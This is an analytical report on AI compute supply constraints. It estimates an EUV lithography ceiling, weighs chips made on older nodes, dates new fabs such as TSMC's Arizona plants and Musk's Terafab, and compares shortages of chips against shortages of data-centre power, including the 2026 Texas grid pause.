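| Machines average 150 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 354–383 |
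| Each gigawatt needs 20% more exposures | 148–160 |
| AI gets half of the machine time | 89–96 |

Uncertainty about the actual speed of today's machines matters more than any plausible change in ASML's output. Patel says he left out future speed improvements to keep the calculation simple, and these will raise the ceiling somewhat. ASML plans to introduce the NXE:3800F, rated at 260 wafers an hour, in small numbers in 2027. If every machine shipped in 2028 and 2029 were this model, the average speed of all machines in place in 2030 would rise by 4–5%. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. In an October interview reproduced in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), Dassen described these as a fast way to add capacity. The company has not published the total gain from these upgrades, so the 10% in the table is a guess. A much larger increase, to 330 wafers an hour, depends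 on a light source twice as powerful as today's. ASML has demonstrated this light source but does not expect it to deliver that speed until 2031.

Tom's Hardware calculates that the NXE:3800F will add 21,600 exposures a month per machine, which assumes that it runs at its rated speed without a break. If machines reach only a third of their rating, as Patel's figure of 75 implies, and run 90% of the time, the gain is about 6,300. Tom's Hardware notes that the gain for a fab also depends on the number of exposures per wafer and on the fab's other equipment.

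The number of exposures per gigawatt may rise. ASML (2026) said in prepared remarks for its July investor call that memory makers are replacing DUV multi-patterning with single EUV exposures, which makes each wafer cheaper to print but uses more EUV time. On the other hand, the size of a wafer suggests that the recipe may overstate the number of N3 wafers needed for a gigawatt. If it does, Patel's figure of 2 million exposures is too high and the ceiling is too low.

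AI's share of the machines is easier to check. The wafer count for 2027 gave 30–33 gigawatts. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would occupy 105 to 116 machines, or about a third of those in place in January 2027. Most of the rest print other logic chips and ordinary memory. AI should already be using most N3 wafers by then, so much of any further increase in its share would have to come from other process nodes and from DRAM.

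*High-NA* machines, ASML's newest type, gather light over a wider angle and print finer detail. Customers have reported that, for some layers, one High-NA exposure can replace three standard ones and cut the number of related process steps from about 100 to 10. Suppose a future chip needs 20 standard exposures, including three for each of two layers. If High-NA machines printed those two layers with one exposure each, the standard machines would make 14 exposures per wafer instead of 20 and could print 43% more wafers.

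Few factories will be ready to do this before 2030. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel already uses High-NA machines for some layers of a processor in volume production. Intel has exposed more than a million wafers on them, which is less than two years' work for one standard machine at Patel's rate. Samsung plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028, beginning with memory. TSMC does not expect to start until around 2030, and an analyst on ASML's July call said that TSMC had called the machines too expensive. High-NA will therefore probably affect the ceiling more in the early 2030s than in this decade.

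### Making AI chips on older process nodes

Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone, so one way around an EUV shortage would be to make older accelerators again. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued for this. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip. The interviewer suggested that old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

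Dylan Patel accepts that companies may do this if computing power becomes valuable enough, but he expects it to help much less than the FLOP figures suggest. Those figures compare the chips at 16 bits. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic but its newer chips mainly for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process, so the comparison understates how far the newer chips have advanced.

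His main argument is that chips made on an older process have to exchange more data. Large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models on groups of 160 GPUs. An older process puts less computing power on each chip, so the work has to spread over more chips, and more data has to cross the slower links between them. These losses combine with those from lower memory bandwidth and slower networking.

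Patel says that Blackwell runs two large models about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper, when each user receives 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The chips' FLOP figures would suggest a gain of only two or three times. But he points out that both chips use the same process node, so the 20-fold gain shows the value of better system design and is little guide to how much performance is lost on an older node. Designers could use some of these improvements in 7-nanometre chips, but Patel says that others, including parts of Rubin's design, would not work there. His figure also measures how fast a model answers users, and the loss in training performance could be quite different.

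Joining more old chips in one package would reduce the communication losses. Huawei put two chips in one of its AI processors, and Tesla built a wafer-sized system of 25 chips, though without HBM. But manufacturers can package N3 chips the same way, so packaging does not close the gap between the two nodes. Larger packages also run into limits on cooling, networking and memory bandwidth.

Even 50 gigawatts looks optimistic given the estimated wafer output. The interviewer assumed that 7-nanometre output might be similar to N3 output, which he put at 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. At Rubin's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would supply about 33 gigawatts, and each would do less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Reaching this total would also require taking every 7-nanometre wafer from its current customers.

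Older accelerators would still need some EUV, because their memory is made with it. Patel estimates that about 0.8 million of the 2 million exposures are for DRAM, so a 7-nanometre system with as much memory per gigawatt as Rubin would need about 40% as much EUV time. New 7-nanometre fabs would also need more of ASML's *immersion* machines, its most advanced DUV type. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these in 2026 and plans to raise that by 30% in 2027, but it is struggling to keep up with orders for its machines overall.

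### Using the ceiling in a forecast

The ceiling is how much AI computing capacity could be produced if every EUV machine in the world printed AI chips and no other input ran short. This counts the machines as one pool, although TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel each own some of them, and TSMC cannot print N3 wafers on a machine in a Korean memory fab. A company that wants to expand needs new machines from ASML, and late deliveries can hold it back even while the global total is well above what AI uses. This would explain why Wei complained about slow toolmakers in 2026, when the ceiling was 71–86 gigawatts and the estimate from N3 wafers was only 20–22.

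Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 is therefore plausible for new fabs but looks early for all the world's lithography machines. The machines in place in January 2028 could support 114–129 gigawatts, about four times the wafer-based estimate for 2027. To reach that level in one year, AI chips would have to displace nearly all other advanced chips, and memory, packaging and electricity would have to keep pace.

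The ceiling is more useful for judging long-run growth. It roughly doubles from 2027 to 2030. AI chip output, measured in gigawatts, can grow faster than that while chipmakers shift machine time from other products to AI. Once AI's share stops rising, output can grow only as fast as the number and speed of the machines. With 110 new machines a year, the total number rises by 16–18% during 2030. A forecaster who extends 2024–26 growth rates to the end of the decade has to check what share of the world's machines that would require, and whether chipmakers will have cleanrooms ready when ASML delivers the new ones.

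## Dating a new chip factory: permits, construction and ramp-up

A new EUV machine can't be used until its owner has a cleanroom to put it in, so forecasts of chip supply depend on when fabs will open. TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That makes three to five years from the start of construction to planned output. These figures exclude permitting and the time a company spends deciding whether to build.

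### The stages in order

Once a company has decided to invest and chosen a site, it needs permits and a detailed design. Builders then put up the outer structure, or *shell*, on foundations stiff enough to protect the lithography machines from vibration. Inside, they fit out the cleanroom with air filters and pipes for very pure water, gases and chemicals. Toolmakers deliver and install the machines, which the industry calls *tools*. During *qualification*, engineers run test wafers until the chips meet customers' requirements. The last stage is *ramp-up*, when the factory increases production.

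Wei did not split his totals by stage. The stage lengths in the table are assumptions, chosen so that permits take 6 to 12 months and construction through qualification then takes two to three years. The dates are for a US fab that a company approves in January 2027.

| Stage | Assumed length | Can overlap with | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 6–12 months | Tool orders | Jan–Jun 2027 | Jan–Dec 2027 |
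| Shell | 9–12 months | Start of cleanroom work | Jul 2027–Mar 2028 | Jan–Dec 2028 |
| Cleanroom | 6–12 months | End of shell work | Jan–Jun 2028 | Oct 2028–Sep 2029 |
| Tool delivery and installation | 9–12 months | Qualification | Jul 2028–Mar 2029 | Oct 2029–Sep 2030 |
| Qualification | 6 months | End of installation | Jan–Jun 2029 | Jul–Dec 2030 |
| Ramp-up | 12–24 months | Later tool deliveries | Jul 2029–Jun 2030 | Jan 2031–Dec 2032 |

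The fab starts selling wafers between mid-2029 and early 2031, and reaches its planned output between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. In Taiwan, a company that already has the land and permits could reach both stages up to a year earlier. In either country, the company has to order tools early because ASML and other toolmakers cannot keep up with demand.

One TSMC plan has a timeline close to the slow case. The company has applied for a local tax break on a possible $22.6 billion fab near College Station, Texas. Construction would begin in 2027, commercial operations in 2031 and full operations in 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The dates may include some slack, since the application doesn't commit TSMC to buy the land or build on it.

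Forecasters often measure a fab's build time from its public announcement, which can be badly misleading. In April 2026 TSMC told investors it was adding an N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production starting in the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. In October it announced the further Tainan fab planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months ahead. By Wei's rule, neither interval is long enough to build a fab from bare ground, so TSMC had probably begun work, or had a suitable building, well before each announcement.

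Most fabs able to produce wafers in 2028 are therefore already under construction, so a forecaster can try to list them. In a summary of TSMC's October call, 张 says the company has nearly 25 current projects. In the transcript, Wei says nearly 20, which fits his breakdown of 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Some of these projects are packaging plants, which will not make wafers.

An opening date is also a poor guide to output in the first year. Suppose that an N3 fab with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month raises its output steadily from zero over 18 months. By month 12 it is making about 13,300 wafers a month. Then:

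first 12 months: ½ × 12 × 13,300 ≈ 80,000 wafers

12 months at full output: 12 × 20,000 = 240,000 wafers

At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems, the fab's first-year output supports about 1.5 gigawatts, while a year at planned capacity supports about 4.4. Assuming planned capacity from the first day overstates first-year output by a factor of about three. The real error would be larger, because yields are usually lowest at the start.

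The estimate of 30–33 gigawatts from N3 wafers in 2027 is based on constant capacity, but TSMC plans to open two N3 fabs that year, first in Tainan and then in Arizona. If both were the size of the hypothetical fab and started in April and August, they would make about 59,000 wafers by December, enough for roughly one more gigawatt.

### Permits and building times

John VerWey compared building times across countries in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For fabs built between 1990 and 2020, the average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

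These averages include many older, simpler fabs, so they are more useful for comparing countries than for estimating how long an EUV fab takes. VerWey also counts from the start of construction, so his figures leave out the time spent getting permits that a company needs before it can break ground. Those permits therefore cannot explain why American projects took longer once work had begun.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before funding or approving it. A privately financed fab on private land usually avoids this review, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chipmakers federal grants and loans, and accepting the money could trigger one. The shorter form of review, an environmental assessment, can take months. A full environmental impact statement took agencies about four and a half years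 on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality.

In October 2024 the Building Chips in America Act removed this review for many subsidised fabs. A project qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- construction began by the end of 2024;
- the federal support consists only of loans or loan guarantees; or
- federal grants cover no more than 10% of the cost.

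The first condition covered projects already under way, including TSMC's first fabs in Arizona. A fab approved in 2027 would instead have to qualify through the size or form of its subsidy.

The 2024 law did not change the requirements for air permits, which fabs need whether or not they take federal money. Fabs use solvents, acids and fluorinated gases, and they have large backup generators. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that would be a major source of pollution needs a permit before construction starts. The permitting authority, often a state or county agency, has up to a year to decide after it receives a complete application, and preparing the application takes additional time. A company can sometimes qualify for a simpler permit by accepting a limit on its emissions. The 6 to 12 months in the timeline assume that the company has its application ready on the day it approves the fab.

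### Why chipmakers invest cautiously

Permits may delay a project by a year, but a chipmaker's doubts about future demand can delay it much longer. TSMC cut its capital spending in each of the two years after ChatGPT was released.

Fabs are expensive enough to explain the hesitation. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single 2-nanometre production module, which can process about 20,000 wafers a month, costs $25–35 billion. Recouping that money also takes a long time. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that N3 production began ramping up in late 2022 and that some of the equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027, meaning that TSMC would no longer be deducting its cost from profits. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that margins are generally very high from that point on. A fab approved in January 2027 would open between mid-2029 and early 2031. If its tools depreciate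 at the same pace, its most profitable years would begin around the mid-2030s.

Nobody can predict demand that far ahead. In July 2026 Wei said he expected it to stay very strong until probably 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether there would be a dip before then. A fab approved now could open just as that period ends. Memory makers built for the previous boom and then lost money in 2023. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI developers slowed their work on new models.

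On TSMC's January earnings call (TSMC, 2026), Wei said that the planned spending made him very nervous and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. He was more confident by July, but he still described TSMC's demand estimate as a judgement that "might not be correct".

TSMC still raised its 2026 capital budget. It set a range of $52–56 billion in January, said in April that it expected to spend near the top of that range, raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. The July budget is about 60% of the $101 billion in capital spending over the previous three years combined. According to TSMC, 70–80% of the budget goes to advanced process technologies, about 10% to specialty chips and the rest to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. 张 reports that analysts forecast an average of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion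 and UBS at $90 billion.

TSMC may spend less than it budgeted for 2026. Its capital spending was $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, for a total of $40.6 billion. To reach $60 billion, the bottom of its budgeted range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second, its highest so far this year. If it falls short, late tool deliveries are a more likely reason than a decision to invest less.

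TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process node once the node reached its target, but it is now building more N3 fabs several years after N3 went into production. Competition may have played some part in this. In April, Wei said TSMC plans its capacity around customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July he said it always considers the competition, and in October he said it did not want to leave business to others.

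A cautious chipmaker can still prepare for a boom at moderate cost by building the shell early and buying the tools later. With a finished shell, it can respond to new demand about a year and a half sooner than if it had only an empty field. In the Texas plan, buildings and other property account for $8.6 billion and tools for $14 billion, most of it budgeted for 2030. If demand weakened before then, the company would own an empty building but would not have paid for the machines. An analyst asked Wei in April whether TSMC would build cleanrooms ahead of need, and Wei answered only that it was speeding up both its cleanrooms and its tool purchases.

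### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with production planned for 2024. Construction began in April 2021, and the company held a ceremony for the first tools in December 2022. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers with the skills to install equipment in such an advanced plant. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date, according to company remarks copied on the industry forum SemiWiki. That was about three and a half years after construction began, longer than Wei's rule allows.

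In December 2022 TSMC announced a second fab, which it expected to open in 2026. In January 2024 it postponed the opening to 2027 or 2028, and linked the delay to customers' demand and to how much support the US government would offer. It then brought the date forward as demand for AI chips grew. The building was complete by April 2026, and in October TSMC was installing tools and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its previous plan. The fab will make N3 wafers, although Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) calls it a 2-nanometre fab, which contradicts TSMC's own statements.

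| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| First production target | 2024 | 2026 |
| Tool installation began | December 2022 | During 2026 |
| Volume production | Q4 2024 | Q3 2027 (planned) |
| Announcement to production | About 4.5 years | About 4.7 years |
| Tool installation to production | 22–24 months | 9–21 months |

TSMC's second Arizona fab will have taken slightly longer than the first from announcement to production, because TSMC chose to wait. But the stage that delayed the first fab, from installing tools to volume production, should be shorter. TSMC's plan implies 9 to 21 months for this stage, a wide range because the company gave only the year installation would start. Because this is still a plan, the evidence for faster work in Arizona will remain incomplete until late 2027.

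TSMC has brought its third Arizona fab forward as well. It originally promised 2-nanometre production there before the end of the decade, but Wei told investors in October 2025 that the company would move to that technology sooner, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. In April 2026 he said that experience in Arizona had given TSMC much more confidence than a year earlier, and by late 2026 the company had broken ground on a fifth fab. Such experience probably does shorten projects, since contractors and installers who have finished one fab can move to the next. How much process know-how technicians brought from Taiwan is a separate question.

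News reports differ on how much TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona. The total was $165 billion in October 2025, and TSMC added $100 billion in July 2026, bringing it to $265 billion. An analyst used that total on the July call, and Wei did not correct it. TSMC has not set a timetable for the spending. Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and customers' demand, so dividing $265 billion by an assumed number of years would not give a forecast. If all the money went into 2-nanometre fabs, it would pay for capacity of 150,000 to 210,000 wafers a month at Tom's Hardware's estimate of costs, about as much as TSMC's whole N3 capacity in mid-2026. The true figure will be lower because some of the money is for packaging plants.

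### Terafab and the speed of a newcomer

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla intend to build a giant fab called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. It would make logic and memory chips and package them on the same site. The intended uses include Tesla's robots and driverless taxis, and data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

The official record on SpaceX's proposed Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, is so far mostly about taxes and permits. County commissioners voted 4–1 for a tax abatement on 3 June 2026, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The state announced the project in August, with a $30 million grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). A filing with the Texas Comptroller, who oversees the state's finances, says construction of the first phase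 will start in 2026 and finish in 2028.

It is less clear whether construction had begun by early December. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites Dodge Construction Network data that count the first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a Russian report from the end of November, describes photographs of new buildings on the site. But the official construction window opened only on 1 December, and county staff were still reviewing permits. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports a groundbreaking in its headline, but in the article officials call the permit filings a step towards breaking ground. Preparatory work may have started while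 the main fab waited for approval.

Musk's companies aim to have a working test chip from a research site in Austin in May or June 2027 and to start mass production at Terafab in the third quarter of 2028. Counting from 1 December 2026, they would have 19 to 22 months to build and equip the fab. VerWey's average for Taiwan was about 21 months, so fabs have been built this fast before, though most of them were simpler. By Wei's rule, first production would come between December 2028 and December 2029. A fab built at the average American speed of the 2010s would open in June 2029.

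The chipmaking schedule looks harder to meet than the building schedule. Terafab's first test chip would contain SRAM, a simple kind of memory that engineers use to check whether a new process works. By July 2026, TSMC had reached that stage with A14, its next major process after the 2-nanometre generation, and reported that close to 90% of its test SRAM worked. It doesn't plan volume production until 2028, at least 17 months later. Terafab would go from its first working SRAM to mass production in 13 to 16 months, with a process more advanced than 2 nanometres and no experience of running a fab. Wei says TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. Terafab could skip much of that development if Intel, which joined the project in April, supplied a process that already worked.

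Musk told Tesla fans in October that Terafab would start with existing equipment, modify it to process more wafers and build custom machines wherever a bottleneck appeared, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*. These changes could help later but are unlikely to speed up the first phase, because engineers have to requalify modified tools, and developing a replacement for an EUV machine would take far longer than building the fab.

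The project as described would also need far more money than has been announced. The state puts the first phase at $16.8 billion. County documents give about $55 billion for the initial phase and up to $119 billion in total, so the state and the county may be using "phase" differently. The next table converts these sums into monthly wafer capacity, using Tom's Hardware's figure of $25–35 billion for 20,000 wafers a month.

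| Investment | Wafers a month at that cost |
|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 10,000–13,000 |
| $55 billion | 31,000–44,000 |
| $119 billion | 68,000–95,000 |
| $1,250–1,750 billion | 1,000,000 |

Even the largest published budget would pay for less than a tenth of the million wafers a month that Musk has talked about, even with nothing spent on memory or packaging. Fortune (2026) reports that Terafab is supposed to cover 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building, and to produce over a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing capacity a year. At Patel's rate, all the EUV machines likely to exist in January 2030 could print chips for fewer than 200 gigawatts a year, so meeting the target would require either several times that many machines or chips that use far less EUV time.

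Terafab could still add to supply more modestly, by housing TSMC production. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the site's capacity, but said that TSMC would have to run any fab it used. Earlier that month Musk had written on social media that his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves and that TSMC could sublease part of it, "but nothing more than that". The two positions may be compatible if TSMC runs only the part it leases. Musk would then supply the shell and perhaps the cleanroom, where a fast builder can save the most time, and TSMC would supply the process and the staff.

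## Telling whether data centres and electricity run short first

A new fab adds to training compute only when its chips reach a building with enough electricity to run them. By Patel's figures, that building takes less than a year to put up, far less than a fab, which suggests that chips will usually take longer to supply than buildings. But electricity can take much longer to arrive than the building takes to put up, and in August 2026 Texas stopped approving large new grid connections for data centres.

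### What a site needs

A data centre developer needs land, approval from local and state authorities, electricity, cooling, and enough electricians and plumbers to install everything. The site also needs transformers, which lower the power line's voltage to a level the equipment can use. The electricity can come from the public grid or from generators on the site. The industry calls on-site generation *behind the meter*.

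Most of the work on a data centre happens at the same time, so the slowest item sets the opening date. Suppose the building takes 10 months, its transformers 18 and its grid connection 36 (all invented figures). The site opens after 36 months. Adding up the lead times, a common mistake, would give 64. If on-site generators that arrive in 12 months replace the grid connection, the site opens after 18 months, because the transformers are now the slowest item.

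The turbine and fuel-cell times in the table come from DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, a June 2026 analysis. The shorter installation time is Nvidia's claim about the largest cloud companies and its new Rubin systems, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The longer time is Patel's figure for slower cloud companies.

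| Item | Time needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building | Under a year |
| Gas turbines | Up to five years |
| Fuel cells | Months |
| Installing accelerators and putting them to work | One to six months |
| Texas grid approval, 75 megawatts or more | Unknown: approvals stopped on 3 August |

It is harder to predict when electrical transformers will run short. Coffel argues in *We're fighting over GPUs and memory* that who can expand first may depend on the factories making electrical equipment and the supply of skilled tradespeople. He is an executive at a company that supplies the industry, so he has an interest in making this argument. For a particular project, the delivery dates in its equipment orders are a better guide than any industry average.

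Developers also need more generating capacity than the accelerators draw. Losses add 20–30%. Patel says that turbines run at about 90% of their rating, and that the largest American grid aims for about 20% spare capacity. Taking 25% for losses:

1 gigawatt of AI capacity × 1.25 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.7 gigawatts of generators

Labour may be the scarcest of these inputs after electricity. Patel's interviewer recalled that about 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would take about 83,000 workers and 100 gigawatts more than 400,000, if every site reached its peak at once. The interviewer said the United States has 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees that labour is a very large constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thinks developers will respond by ordering whole sections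 of data centres from factories in Asia, with power, cooling and network cables already installed, so they need fewer workers on site.

### Patel and Wei against DIGITIMES

Patel argues that electricity supply can grow because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make combined-cycle gas turbines, the most efficient kind, but his firm tracks 16 suppliers of gas-fired equipment, some of which adapt aircraft or ship engines. He says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts of such equipment, and he expects about half the capacity developers add towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter (supplied on site rather than through the grid).

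These alternatives cost more, up to $3,500 a kilowatt compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. With 1.7 gigawatts of generators for each gigawatt of AI capacity, the difference is about $3.3 billion, or 7% of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity. A developer with chips on order would probably pay that to avoid waiting several years.

He also sees spare capacity on the existing grid for most of the year, because the grid is sized for the hottest days of summer. He estimates that batteries and small plants that run only at peak times could free a fifth of the grid's roughly 1,000 gigawatts, but he concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

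Patel's argument is stronger for the next few years than for 2030. He expects 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States in 2026. If all of it needed new generators, they would have to total 33 gigawatts. His interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three big turbine makers could produce 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. On the same assumption, 200 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, the ceiling Patel derives from EUV machines, would require 333 gigawatts of generators a year. Other suppliers would then have to grow enormously, or the grid would have to supply much of the difference.

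C.C. Wei of TSMC agreed with Patel in January 2026. He told analysts that his cloud customers had told him silicon was the bottleneck, and that TSMC had itself checked the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems. Stratechery quotes him as saying "Everything, so far, so good" about that supply.

DIGITIMES reached the opposite conclusion five months later. Its main evidence is that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections. That total includes power plants and batteries as well as large electricity users, so it shows how slow the process is but doesn't measure how much AI capacity is delayed. DIGITIMES also reports that fuel cells can be running within months, which supports Patel's argument. But the supply is still small. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, is aiming for 2 to 5 gigawatts of capacity, and a single Oracle project will use 2.45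 gigawatts of Bloom's fuel cells.

Roland Berger's *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) also puts electricity first, but adds that racks that draw more power are harder to supply and cool within the data centre. Patel says a rack now draws 120–140 kilowatts and that one in a coming Nvidia generation will draw almost a megawatt. An older data centre may therefore be unable to house the newest chips even if it has a good grid connection.

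Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different buyers. Wei's cloud customers had planned their power supply years ahead, while the delays that DIGITIMES describes most affect developers who join the queue now.

### The pause in Texas

About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and said no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, power and water use, and effects on neighbours, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

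ERCOT, which runs the grid, responded the same day by halting a joint study of large power users and no longer approving data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres.

Only the second pause had clearly ended by late November. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The new permits therefore didn't show that Texas had lifted the whole freeze, as many people assumed. By early November, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Its reports were due on 10 December, and regulators were to discuss them a week later.

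Developers had two possible ways around the grid pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or sites that rely entirely on their own generators. But gas generators sometimes need air permits, and the environmental agency was not supposed to issue those between 21 September and mid-November. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency approved one for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre after permitting resumed.

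The size of ERCOT's queue is a poor guide to how much will be built. In August it held requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres, while the grid's record demand was a little over 90 gigawatts. In September ERCOT provisionally placed 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 127.9 in a second, and excluded 302.2 from the study. (The three add up to more than 474, so the two counts must differ in date or method.) A place in the queue costs little compared with building a data centre. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large users had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the study, which for a gigawatt site is $50 million, about 0.1% of its cost.

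Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027. She promised a moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes new rules, including ones that give local communities more freedom to restrict them. The legislature sits until May. A majority of state senators have signed one bill as authors, and it would take effect in September 2027, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval.

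How much the moratorium matters depends on that distinction. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites estimates from the research firm Modo Energy that data centres in Texas account for 25 gigawatts under construction, 4.6 gigawatts with permits, and 90 gigawatts that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. If the 25 gigawatts measure power at the site, those projects could hold 19–21 gigawatts of AI capacity, roughly what TSMC's entire N3 output for AI could fill in 2026. They will open over several years and some will do other work, but they make it plausible that Texas has more buildings on the way than chips to put in them. Brandt Vermillion of Modo similarly argues that chip supply should be the greater worry if Hinojosa spares projects with permits.

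The grid pause is a more immediate threat, because it can stop a finished data centre from switching on. Patel says the Trump administration made air permits much easier to get, but that does not remove the pause, because Texas regulators and ERCOT decide who connects to the Texas grid. Hinojosa will also appoint members of the bodies that oversee connections and environmental permits, and Vermillion expects projects that depend on tax breaks and off-grid engines to have a much harder time.

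### Signs that separate the two cases

If data centres and electricity run short before chips do, companies end up with chips in storage rather than empty buildings with power. They seldom publish a count of either, so forecasters have to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | If powered buildings are short | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a chip's delivery to its first use | Rises | Stays short or falls |
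| Chip orders | Customers postpone deliveries | Customers ask for more and pay early |
| Rent for a building with power | Rises | Falls as space stays empty |
| Rent for accelerators already running | Rises | Rises |

The last sign could result from a shortage of either chips or electricity, though many people read it as proof of a chip shortage. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said customers were renewing rentals of its old Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate. A Hopper chip in a working data centre is already installed and powered, so a shortage of either chips or electricity raises its value.

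The time companies take to put delivered GPUs to use is more informative. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that over the past year it had cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions. It also said that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in the latest quarter and that demand still exceeded supply. Similarly, Nvidia claims that large cloud companies put Rubin systems to work in about a month, half the time its previous generation took.

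Both facts suggest that the biggest companies do not have a large stock of idle chips, but they could also be true of a careful buyer with too few buildings. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, explained that chips have shorter lead times than data centres and that the company can stagger their installation. If it orders chips only for buildings that are nearly ready, none will sit in storage, whichever input is scarce. The shorter lead times do not show that chips are plentiful either, because a large customer may have reserved its share long before.

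### The evidence from late 2026

The clearest sign of trouble building data centres came from companies that rent out computing power. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because some of the GPU capacity it had contracted from outside suppliers would arrive late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* links this to electricity shortages and local opposition. That is the newspaper's interpretation, and late chips or trouble raising money could have caused the same delay. UDN reported that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the newer companies renting out computing power, fell about 5% after the news.

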